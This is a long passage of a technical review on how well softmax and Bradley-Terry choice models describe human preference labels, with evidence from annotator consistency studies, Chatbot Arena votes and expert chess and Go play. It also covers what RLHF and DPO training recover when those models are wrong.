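The amount of disagreement also doesn't show whether annotators have different tastes or are each inconsistent. If four annotators had identical tastes and each picked the better answer 88% of the time, at least one would differ from the others on 40% of pairs, leaving ties aside. That is about the rate in MultiPref, so noise within each person could account for all the disagreement there, but so could differences between people.

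### Why single labels cannot separate noise from disagreement

Suppose that 80% of the labels for a pair favour answer A. Each person might pick A 80% of the time, or 80% of people might always pick A while the rest always pick B. If each person labels the pair once, both populations produce the same data, however many people take part. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same people again. The chance that a person gives the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, in the first population and 100% in the second.

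Labels that identify the annotator are a partial substitute. If one person picks the shorter answer in nearly every pair and another picks the longer, their tastes probably differ. But this inference requires assuming which features people care about, and it doesn't show whether either person would make a particular pick again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

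If every pick were equally reliable, that rate would mean people choose the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4 times the labeller temperature. Reliability could be somewhat higher, because a change from a preference to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat. Close calls do not explain all the inconsistency, because the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

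People repeated 74% of their choices when they had first called the chosen option "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A softmax model predicts this pattern, but so does any other model in which errors become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. With 75 comparisons, the difference could also be due to chance.

This test suggests that each person's labels on chatbot answers contain much more noise than individual choices did in the snack experiment discussed earlier. In that experiment, repeated questions showed that most of the apparent noise in choices between Fruit Snacks and M&M's was stable disagreement between people. Ten people are far too few to say how much noise the chatbot labels contain, and the finding may not carry over to labellers who judge answers to other people's questions.

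### Do labellers have a preference at all?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people sometimes give labels when they have no preference. It draws on a long tradition of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or construct one from whatever the wording brings to mind.

The researchers examined two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers looked for nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. People were inconsistent on 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates unreliability, because the researchers judged that four of the seven prompt pairs differed in how harmful they were. On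 the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same answer twice, with ratings at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

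These examples show that ratings can be very unstable, but the classification adds little. The researchers classify cases mainly by content, calling a case a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference and a constructed preference if it could reasonably be judged in several ways. Their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition. Because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the percentages also don't measure how often people lack a preference in general.

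Ratings may also be less stable than comparisons. PRISM's participants rated two to four answers on one screen, so the same greeting might get a low rating beside a better answer and a high rating beside a worse one. If someone in a generous mood adds 30 points to every rating, the order stays the same, so a direct comparison between two answers would not be affected.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistency can express a weak preference. If someone picks an answer in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to train on that tendency. They object that models of random choice do not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to irrelevant wording. Having no preference causes little trouble for a single pair of answers, because a person who tosses a coin will choose each answer half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model will correctly give them equal scores. Pooling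 labels from different people does cause trouble. If half the labellers favour an answer 90% of the time and the other half toss a coin, the pooled rate is 70%, which makes the gap in quality look much smaller.

Systematic effects are more serious, because more labels will not average them away. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the consistent ones are not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent on any pair of prompts, which could produce at least part of the correlation between consistency and harm ratings.

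A label can be misleading even if it is perfectly repeatable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from comparisons that are hard because an important difference is hidden. If nearly everyone misses a false statement in a fluent answer, the votes may split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model will assign the answers equal quality. Asking the same people again would not reveal the mistake if they overlooked it both times.

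### Do the labels contain cycles?

Researchers who propose alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model often say that human preferences are cyclic, but there is little direct evidence of this from AI training labels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a term to the Bradley-Terry model that lets it represent cycles. They used sets of four answers rated on several qualities to construct synthetic preferences in which three of the answers formed a cycle, and their model learned these cycles. On RewardBench 2, where a model must find the best of four answers, their model had a higher average accuracy than the Bradley-Terry model, at 57.6% versus 55.9% with a 2-billion-parameter network and 71.0% versus 70.1% with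 an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are at most indirect evidence about people, because finding the best answer does not require a model to represent cycles and the extra parameters could have helped in other ways.

Counting cycles in single labels would not settle the question either, because a softmax chooser can produce cycles through noise alone. If it compares three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, its three picks will form a cycle 13% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases when GPT-4o judged long answers, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. People who showed similar rates could still be following the softmax rule.

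A sharper test compares how often cycles run in each direction. Log-odds add up under the softmax rule, so cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A should be exactly as common as cycles in the reverse direction. An excess in one direction would be evidence against the rule, but detecting it takes many judgements of all three pairs, and most training datasets contain only one pair per prompt.

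### Tests on millions of votes

Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, has enough data for such tests if researchers treat each model as an option. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. After fitting the best set of scores, Xing calculated how much of the variation in the log-odds consisted of cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. About 8 in 1,000 simulations gave a share that large.

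The votes depart only slightly from the assumed model. Using a single score per AI model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, after a correction for sampling noise. In a close contest, that is equivalent to misjudging the win rate by about two percentage points.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to test whether the log-odds are additive. For each pair of models, they compared the direct result with the result implied by the two models' records against shared opponents. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct contests with a winner, but the indirect results implied 60.3%.

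For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the indirect ones, almost exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Related models fit less well. With all the scores estimated together, the log-odds were 1.37 times what the gap in scores implied for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of a model, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. In a newer set of votes, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, but the set was too small to establish each one separately.

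Nested logit predicts this pattern for similar options. In the newer votes, similar wording predicted the effect better than similar meaning did. The result also counts against limited attention as the main explanation, since voters who struggled to tell two answers apart should choose between them less decisively. But voters declared ties more often between versions of one model (44% of contests) than between unrelated models (35%), and including all the ties lowered the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21.

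Correcting for related models left the ranking almost unchanged, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one.

Neither analysis shows that individual voters violate the softmax rule, because both pool votes across people and questions, and pooling alone can break the additivity of log-odds. Suppose every vote follows the softmax rule at temperature 1, and half the questions are about coding and half about writing. On coding questions, model A scores three points above B and C, which are tied. On writing questions, A and B are tied at three points above C. Across all votes, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. If log-odds were additive, A would beat C 88% of the time, but it does so 95% of the time.

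Reward models and DPO are less exposed to this problem because they score an answer to a particular prompt. However, they often learn from pairs of answers by the same model, which are about as similar as compared options can be. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in human preferences between summaries of the same text. Pairs written by the same model had log-odds 1.17 times as large as the score gap implied (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24). If that holds generally, an algorithm with one temperature will overstate the differences between such answers by about a sixth. But the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, so it is unclear whether additivity fails for the labels these methods use.

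## Do experts act like noisy optimisers?

Training labels test the softmax rule only indirectly, because nobody can look up the true score of a chatbot answer. Expert play in games is a more favourable test because the players want to win and have practised for years, and a computer can score every option they had.

Knowing people's goals helps researchers identify their mistakes, because behaviour alone does not distinguish the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they want least. In chess, where the goal is known, researchers can easily dismiss that hypothesis and concentrate on the mistakes.

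### Scoring every move

Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth published an early model of this kind, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, in 2011. A chess engine scores the legal moves, and the model converts the gap δ between each move's score and the best move's score into a probability. It multiplies the logarithm of the best move's probability by exp((δ/s)^c), where s and c depend on the player's rating. A softmax would instead subtract δ/τ from that logarithm, with τ as its only parameter. Regan and Haworth also shrink δ when one side is far ahead, because players make larger errors in positions that are already decided. Even among rated players, then, the same gap in engine score does not produce the same error rate in every position.

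Engine scores are also an imperfect measure of a move's worth. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, point out that an engine may score one move above another when both lead to the same result. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players move by move with an engine of similar strength, and reports that departing from the engine's choices can improve a player's results. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that the results of human games from positions that engines rate as equal are reproducibly skewed.

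Anderson and colleagues avoided the problem by using tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data contained 24.6 million positions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from top-level tournaments.

A simple formula matched the shape of the data well. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If a fraction b of the legal moves are blunders, then

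blunder rate = b / [b + c(1 − b)]

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. With these values, the formula gives blunder rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players when half the legal moves are blunders, and 38% and 8% when nine in ten are.

This is a softmax with only two scores, one for sound moves and a lower one for blunders. The scores differ by 2.7 times the temperature for amateurs and 4.6 times for top players. Because there are only two scores, the fit is not evidence for the exponential form in particular. The formula treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning a win into a loss, so the fit doesn't show how the odds of a mistake change with its size.

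### Does one temperature per player fit?

A softmax with a single temperature for each skill level fits players' average behaviour fairly well. Anderson and colleagues found that a given rise in rating cut the blunder rate by about the same proportion, whatever fraction of the legal moves were blunders. A softmax whose temperature falls with skill predicts this as long as blunders are fairly rare.

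Whether a player blundered depended much more on the position than on the player. Raising the fraction of available moves that were blunders by 0.2 increased amateurs' error rate by more than a drop of 600 rating points did, although a 600-point gap makes a game very one-sided. In a data set with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, this fraction alone predicted whether a move was a blunder with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. A fuller description of the position reached 75%, and adding either ratings or time did not improve on that.

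A softmax chooser with a fixed temperature also errs more often when more of the options are bad, so this is not evidence against a fixed temperature. Better evidence comes from comparisons where the softmax rule predicts no difference, or a difference in the other direction.

The two-score softmax gives equal error rates to positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders. Yet Anderson and colleagues could predict blunders in such positions with 70% accuracy on average by looking one move further ahead. When only one move was sound, players went wrong more often if the opponent would also have found it hard to punish the mistake. When there was only one possible blunder, the relationship reversed, and the researchers could not explain why. Players seem to choose moves by how good they look, which varies even among blunders.

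Error rates also depend on how much time is left. Amateurs in three-minute games made errors at a nearly constant rate until about ten seconds remained, when the rate rose sharply. Extra time reduced errors by a larger proportion for stronger players. A player's temperature therefore changes during a game, and by different amounts for different players.

The finding that fits the softmax rule worst is that stronger players blundered *more* often than weaker ones in several positions that recurred thousands of times. In the examples shown, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so a blunder could not have been a clever gamble. If skill means a lower temperature, the softmax rule cannot produce this pattern. Presumably the stronger players had learned a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions. Anderson and colleagues don't report how common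 such positions are, so the finding shows that some error is systematic, but not how much.

### How much of the error do players share?

If everyone chose moves by the softmax rule, with each move's true value as its score, the most popular move in any position would be the best one. A program that always played the most popular move would then play perfectly, even if it had learned only from weak players.

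The Maia chess networks come close to being that program. Their developers trained each one to predict the moves of players in a narrow rating band, using about 10 million games from the website Lichess and no search through future moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the networks play when they strongly favour their top prediction. The weakest appear to beat the players they imitate, because individual players' mistakes average out. The strongest, trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999, plays below that level in all but the fastest games.

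Some of the error is random scatter, as the softmax rule predicts, but play is still far from perfect once that scatter is removed. Some of the remaining error must come from the networks, because a network that doesn't search will struggle to predict a move that a person found by calculating several moves ahead. But a large part is probably error that many players share.

### A softmax around human habits

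Jacob and colleagues added the missing calculation by combining each imitation network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and estimates the value of each move. The search explores a move more when the network gives it a higher probability. Grill and colleagues had already shown that the resulting policy approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty for departing from the network's policy.

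The table shows how often the most likely move was the one the person played, with the best of five penalty settings.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Imitation with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Search improved predictions only slightly for the weakest players, but the gain for 1900-rated players was about ten times the standard error. For them, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with fifteen minutes and an extra fifteen seconds per move, which fits the idea that people plan more when they have time. The weight on the human policy that gave the best predictions was also lower for 1900-rated players than for the others, which again suggests that a single temperature does not fit all players.

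The improvement in playing strength was much larger. With the settings that best predicted human moves, the versions with search won about 88% of their games against imitation alone, both in Go and in chess with the 1900-rated network. With the next smaller penalty, they won 92% in chess and 95% in Go, and still predicted human moves better than imitation did. They predicted worse than imitation only at the smallest penalty.

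A softmax around uniform play would not do nearly as well. At any temperature, its most likely move is the one with the highest score. KataGo, a strong Go program, matched the professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time, depending on the size of the network. A softmax over KataGo's scores would have roughly the same top choices, and so roughly the same accuracy.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the imitation network was trained on about 73,000 professional games and could pick up any habit or shared mistake in them. Its success shows that expert choices depend on something besides value, but it doesn't show what that is.

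The results in chess and Go also don't test the exponential formula, because the search penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from DPO. Write π_h for the human policy, Q(a) for a move's value and λ for the weight on the penalty. The best policy under the search's penalty is then

π(a) = λ π_h(a) / (C − Q(a))

where the constant C makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two moves are equally popular and λ = 1. If their values differ by one point, this formula gives the worse move a probability of 29%, and DPO's exponential formula gives it 27%. If they differ by five points, the figures are 9% and 0.7%. The two formulas therefore disagree most about serious mistakes, and Jacob and colleagues did not compare them on human moves.

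They did use DPO's KL direction in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously. In the version they studied, players cannot talk to each other. Each simulated player maximises expected reward minus λ KL(π ‖ π_h), where π_h is the human-imitating policy. If the opponents' policies are held fixed, the best policy is therefore proportional to π_h(a) exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is the expected reward of action a. This is the DPO formula with π_h as the reference policy.

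At λ = 0.1, this method predicted human orders in 226 games about as accurately as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as high as imitation when playing against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than search with no penalty and predicted human orders better. Two earlier agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning matched only 29% and 38% of human orders.

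This is good evidence that a human prior belongs in a model of skilled play. The evidence for the exponential reward factor is weaker. Adding the reward improved predictions in chess and Go but not clearly in Diplomacy, perhaps partly because the imitation policy already copies people's pursuit of reward. It did make the Diplomacy agent stronger without making it less human. Jacob and colleagues note that a uniform prior would turn their method into quantal response equilibrium, the standard softmax model of games, but they illustrated that case only in a toy game and did not fit it to people.

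This evidence supports one of DPO's two softmaxes, the formula for the trained policy. That formula starts from a model that has learned from human writing, much as these agents start from human play. The other softmax, the Bradley-Terry model of labellers' choices, has no such prior. If labellers also start from habits, as the costly-attention derivation implies, the same evidence is a reason to doubt the plain Bradley-Terry model.

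### Errors that repeat within a person

The softmax rule usually treats each choice as an independent random draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. Suppose the softmax rule gives the shorter route a 90% chance each day. The four-day streak then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the rule still gives the shorter route a 90% chance on the fifth day, because past behaviour doesn't affect the prediction when the goal is known.

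Their alternative applies the softmax to whole policies instead of to each choice separately. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(J(π)/τ), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. An observer starts with this distribution and updates it after each action the person takes. If one walker in ten habitually takes the longer route, a four-day streak of longer routes is unsurprising, and the observer will expect it to continue.

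Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup together. The players were not experts like chess masters, but their goal was just as clear. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary softmax model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, although its only human data were the player's own actions during a game of about three minutes.

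The ordinary softmax did not fail as badly as it appears to have. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. When the researchers removed these actions, the softmax model predicted better, though still worse than the other two models. The researchers also set the temperature to 0.1, the highest value at which the simulated players could still earn a reasonable reward, rather than fitting it to people's choices.

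A better temperature would not have solved the main problem. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the temperature vary with the situation, which could represent chess players in time trouble or people in a confusing kitchen. But at every temperature the softmax rule makes the best action the most likely one, so it cannot represent a cook who takes the same wrong turn every time.

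### Similar routes as separate options

When people demonstrate a movement instead of choosing from a short list, each way of doing it has endless slight variations, and the softmax rule counts every variation as a separate option. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do the same by asking online participants to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid.

In the control group, 47.5% chose the route on the left over an equally long one on the right. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more that closely resembled the right-hand one. The softmax rule predicts that the left route's share would fall to 23%. The researchers' model, LESS, predicts no change, because it divides each route's exponentiated reward by the density of similar routes around it. In the second group, 41% chose the left route.

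That differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one. But the second group had only 37 people, and the 23% is itself an estimate from 40 people in the first. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value from below 0.05 to about 0.08. The result is in the same direction as the laboratory evidence on near-duplicates but strengthens it only slightly.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An algorithm infers preferences from a demonstration by comparing it with other movements the person could have made, in practice a random sample of them. If the sample contains many movements like the demonstration, the softmax rule treats the demonstration as weak evidence. In a task where people kept the mug away from a laptop, LESS's conclusions varied less from sample to sample than the softmax rule's when samples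 had up to 100 movements, but there was no difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the softmax rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so neither result shows which model was more accurate.

Like the other effects of near-duplicates, this one matters little for pairwise labels. With only two options, the correction for similarity cancels, and LESS reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

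### Does a softmax chooser need to know the true values?

Researchers often present the softmax rule as a model of people with limited ability to reason. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* objects that an agent would need perfect estimates of every action's value to follow the rule perfectly. A chess player would have to know exactly how bad each bad move is, and a player who knew that could play the best move instead.

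This goes too far as a claim about behaviour. In the random-utility derivation, people with inexact estimates still follow the softmax rule if their errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. But experts' errors don't look independent. Many chess players misjudge the same position, and individual Overcooked players repeat their own mistakes.

Experts also improve, as does the paper's learner, which applies the softmax rule to estimates that approach the true values over time. An observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards, and infers each action's reward from the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen it. If the learner's errors, added up over T choices, grow no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error per choice shrinks towards zero. But the theorem assumes an agent that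 ends up following the softmax rule exactly, with a temperature the observer knows, and it is not backed by human data.

The guarantee fails if the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best action goes to zero. The observer can then identify the best action but not how much worse the others are. Someone who always picks the first of three options may value the other two just as highly or not at all. An observer would therefore learn little from a flawless expert beyond the best move, because the softmax rule infers how bad each mistake is from how often it occurs relative to the others.

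## What does training recover when the choice model is false?

Suppose half the labels on three answers come from people who read them and follow the softmax rule at temperature 1, with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. The other half come from people who toss a coin without reading. The readers pick A over B 88% of the time, so A wins 69% of all votes, halfway between 88% and 50%. B beats C at the same rate. If log-odds were additive, A would beat C 83% of the time. A actually beats C 74% of the time, and would do so only 75% of the time if every reader picked A.

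No set of scores produces these three rates at any temperature, although everyone who reads the answers follows the rule exactly. Training still returns the best-fitting scores. If the three pairs are equally common, these put A 0.63 points above B and B 0.63 above C, which implies win rates of 65%, 65% and 78%. The order is right, but the gap between A and C is 1.26 points instead of 4.

### The scores depend on which pairs people compared

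Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is false, fitting it gives the scores whose predictions are closest to the true win rates in KL divergence, weighted by how common each pair is. Training DPO with too limited a network leads to the same compromise, but here it is unavoidable even with a network that can give any answer any score.

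Because of the weights, the same labellers can produce different scores. The table shows what training learns in the example above.

| Pairs in the data | Gap A to B | Gap B to C | Gap A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Nearly all A–B and B–C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Nearly all A–B and A–C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Nearly all A–C and B–C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
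| Readers' true scores | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When people rarely compare B with C, training places B only slightly above C, and the scores imply that B wins 56% of the time instead of 69%.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated preferences among 16 items. They trained one model on labels that followed the Bradley-Terry model and another on labels altered to violate it without changing the best-fitting scores. With about 131,000 comparisons, both models came close to those scores. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first model but only to 6.6 for the second. The second model's remaining error reflects how strongly the researchers altered the labels, so it doesn't indicate how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits real data.

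A single set of scores can fit the data perfectly if and only if each answer can be given a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data, the number of times a beats b divided by the number of times b beats a equals h(a)/h(b). The score is then log h. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing answers independently, for instance by taking every "good" answer from a strong language model and every "bad" one from a weak model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's. These scores need not measure quality, because an answer that the strong model is twice as likely to write gets a score of 0.69 whether or not it is any better.

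Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit datasets in which each good answer is an edited version of a bad one, because the two answers are then far from independent. But independence is only a sufficient condition for the model, so the model may still hold without it.

### Measuring the misfit

For DPO, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far preferences are from fitting any set of scores in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of answers. In the example, the log-odds are 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and −1.05 for C over A, which add up to 0.55. If the log-odds were differences between scores, they would cancel and the sum would be zero. The authors square this sum, average it over randomly drawn triples of answers, and call the result the triangle-curl. They prove that it is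 zero if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles make it positive, but so can preferences with a consistent order, as in the example.

Their main theorem bounds DPO's excess loss, which is its loss minus that of a predictor free to give every pair its own win rate. With unlimited data, the lowest excess loss DPO can reach is at most a term for the network's limitations plus 1/24 of the triangle-curl. A larger network shrinks the first term but leaves the triangle-curl unchanged. If all the true and predicted win rates also lie between δ and 1 − δ, no network can bring the excess loss below δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. The theorem assumes that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, and it excludes pairs on which everyone agrees.

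If the three answers in the example are equally likely, the triangle-curl is 0.068. The upper bound is then 0.0028, close to the actual excess loss of 0.0023. With δ = 0.2, the lower bound is 0.0005. The lower bound becomes very weak when some preferences are strong. At δ = 0.01, it is only 1/60,000 of the triangle-curl.

A small excess loss also limits how often DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction. Wills and colleagues count a pair as correct if training raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's. They prove that the share of correct pairs falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, this bound allows a shortfall of nearly 7 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fitted scores have the right order. We therefore can't tell much about whether the trained policy favours the wrong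 answers just by knowing that the choice model is false, without also knowing why it is false.

### Hidden context

Differences between people can change the order of the answers' scores, whereas coin flips only shrink the gaps between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. They prove that if people compare all pairs of answers equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers.

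At the best fit, no small change in an answer's score can improve the loss, which is true only when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the observed win rates. In the opening example, A's average win rate is 72% both in the data and in the fitted model, although the model gets each individual pair wrong.

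Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 10 points to the other 20%, for an average gain of 1.2 points. If everyone follows the softmax rule at temperature 1, only 42% of labels favour the answer that mentions the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out even though mentioning it is better on average.

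At a temperature of 10, 53% of labels would favour mentioning the grant. The logistic curve is nearly straight when gaps are small compared with the temperature, so a preference ten times as strong shifts the vote almost ten times as much. At a temperature of 1, the curve flattens well before a gap of ten points, so the low-income students' preference, though ten times as strong, shifts the vote only about twice as much. This kind of noise carries information about how much people care, unlike the coin flips in the opening example.

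Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, then under very mild conditions training ranks answers by their average value. They also show that without such an assumption, no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons by people who always pick what they prefer, however many comparisons it has. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend this impossibility result to people who choose with noise, including softmax choosers. To recover the ranking, the algorithm would need to know something about who gave each label.

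Shirali and colleagues also show how sensitive the Borda ranking can be to the mix of answers. In their example, half of the users give answers 1, 2 and 3 rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Answer 2 has the highest average reward, but only by half a point over answer 1. If answers 1 and 2 are equally common and answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the data, DPO prefers answer 2. If answer 3 makes up 4%, DPO prefers answer 1, because answer 1 does better against answer 3 than answer 2 does. Such a small change can reverse the ranking because the vote between answers 1 and 2 is almost tied, with 49.8% for answer 1.

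The Borda result assumes that the model can score each answer separately and has data on many answers to the same prompt. Most preference datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt, so a model that memorised a separate score for each answer could match any win rate. In such data, hidden context causes problems when the network generalises from one prompt to another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some labellers picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. These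 figures do not isolate the effect of the choice model, because any compromise between the two goals would probably do worse on jailbreaks than harmlessness training alone. But they show that a reward model can learn a mixture of standards that no labeller was asked to apply.

### How much value can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be in the worst case. They assume that each person follows the softmax rule with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best policy's average utility to that of the policy the algorithm learns. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

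They prove that if each person labels one pair, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below

(1/2τ) × (1 + e^(−1/τ)) / (1 − e^(−1/τ))

where τ is the labeller temperature. The less noisy the labellers are, the worse this gets. If they pick the best possible answer over the worst 73% of the time (τ = 1), the limit is 1.08. If they do so 99.3% of the time (τ = 0.2), it is 2.5. Two-stage training and DPO have no better guarantee than this and can do worse. When nothing holds the policy near the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues show that their distortion is at most the square of the limit, which is 1.17 at τ = 1 and 6.4 at τ = 0.2.

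The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. At τ = 0.2, suppose 4.8% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while everyone else gives A 0 and every other answer 0.02. Every pairwise vote then splits 50-50, so the data don't single out A, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other answer. The ratio makes the loss look larger than it is, because A's average utility is 0.048 and the others' is 0.019, a difference of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

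Keeping the policy close to the reference policy can greatly increase distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of two-stage training and DPO can then grow exponentially with 1/τ. In their proof, nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the reference policy almost never gives, so the scores of A and B depend on how each does against C. If a small minority strongly likes B, B can score higher than A even though A is far better on average. The trained policy cannot move much probability to C, so it favors B over A.

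This example depends on training pairs that look very different from what the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues have not shown that exponential distortion can occur when the pairs match the policy's output, as they roughly do if engineers collect comparisons of the model's own answers. Engineers who train on comparisons between other models' answers have more reason to worry about this distortion.

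### Small errors with large effects

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour instead of comparisons. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias in behaviour, if an adversary designs it, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

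Both can be true under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 1% of labels are coin flips and the algorithm doesn't account for them. It infers a gap of 0.99 points between two answers when the true gap is 1, but only 5.3 when the true gap is 10, because the coin flips raise the rate at which people pick the worse answer from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 200. When win rates stay between 5% and 95%, an error of one percentage point in a win rate changes the inferred gap by at most about 0.2 points. This change has no limit as win rates approach 0% or 100%. Large errors of this kind mostly affect the size of the gap, which matters less than getting the order wrong.

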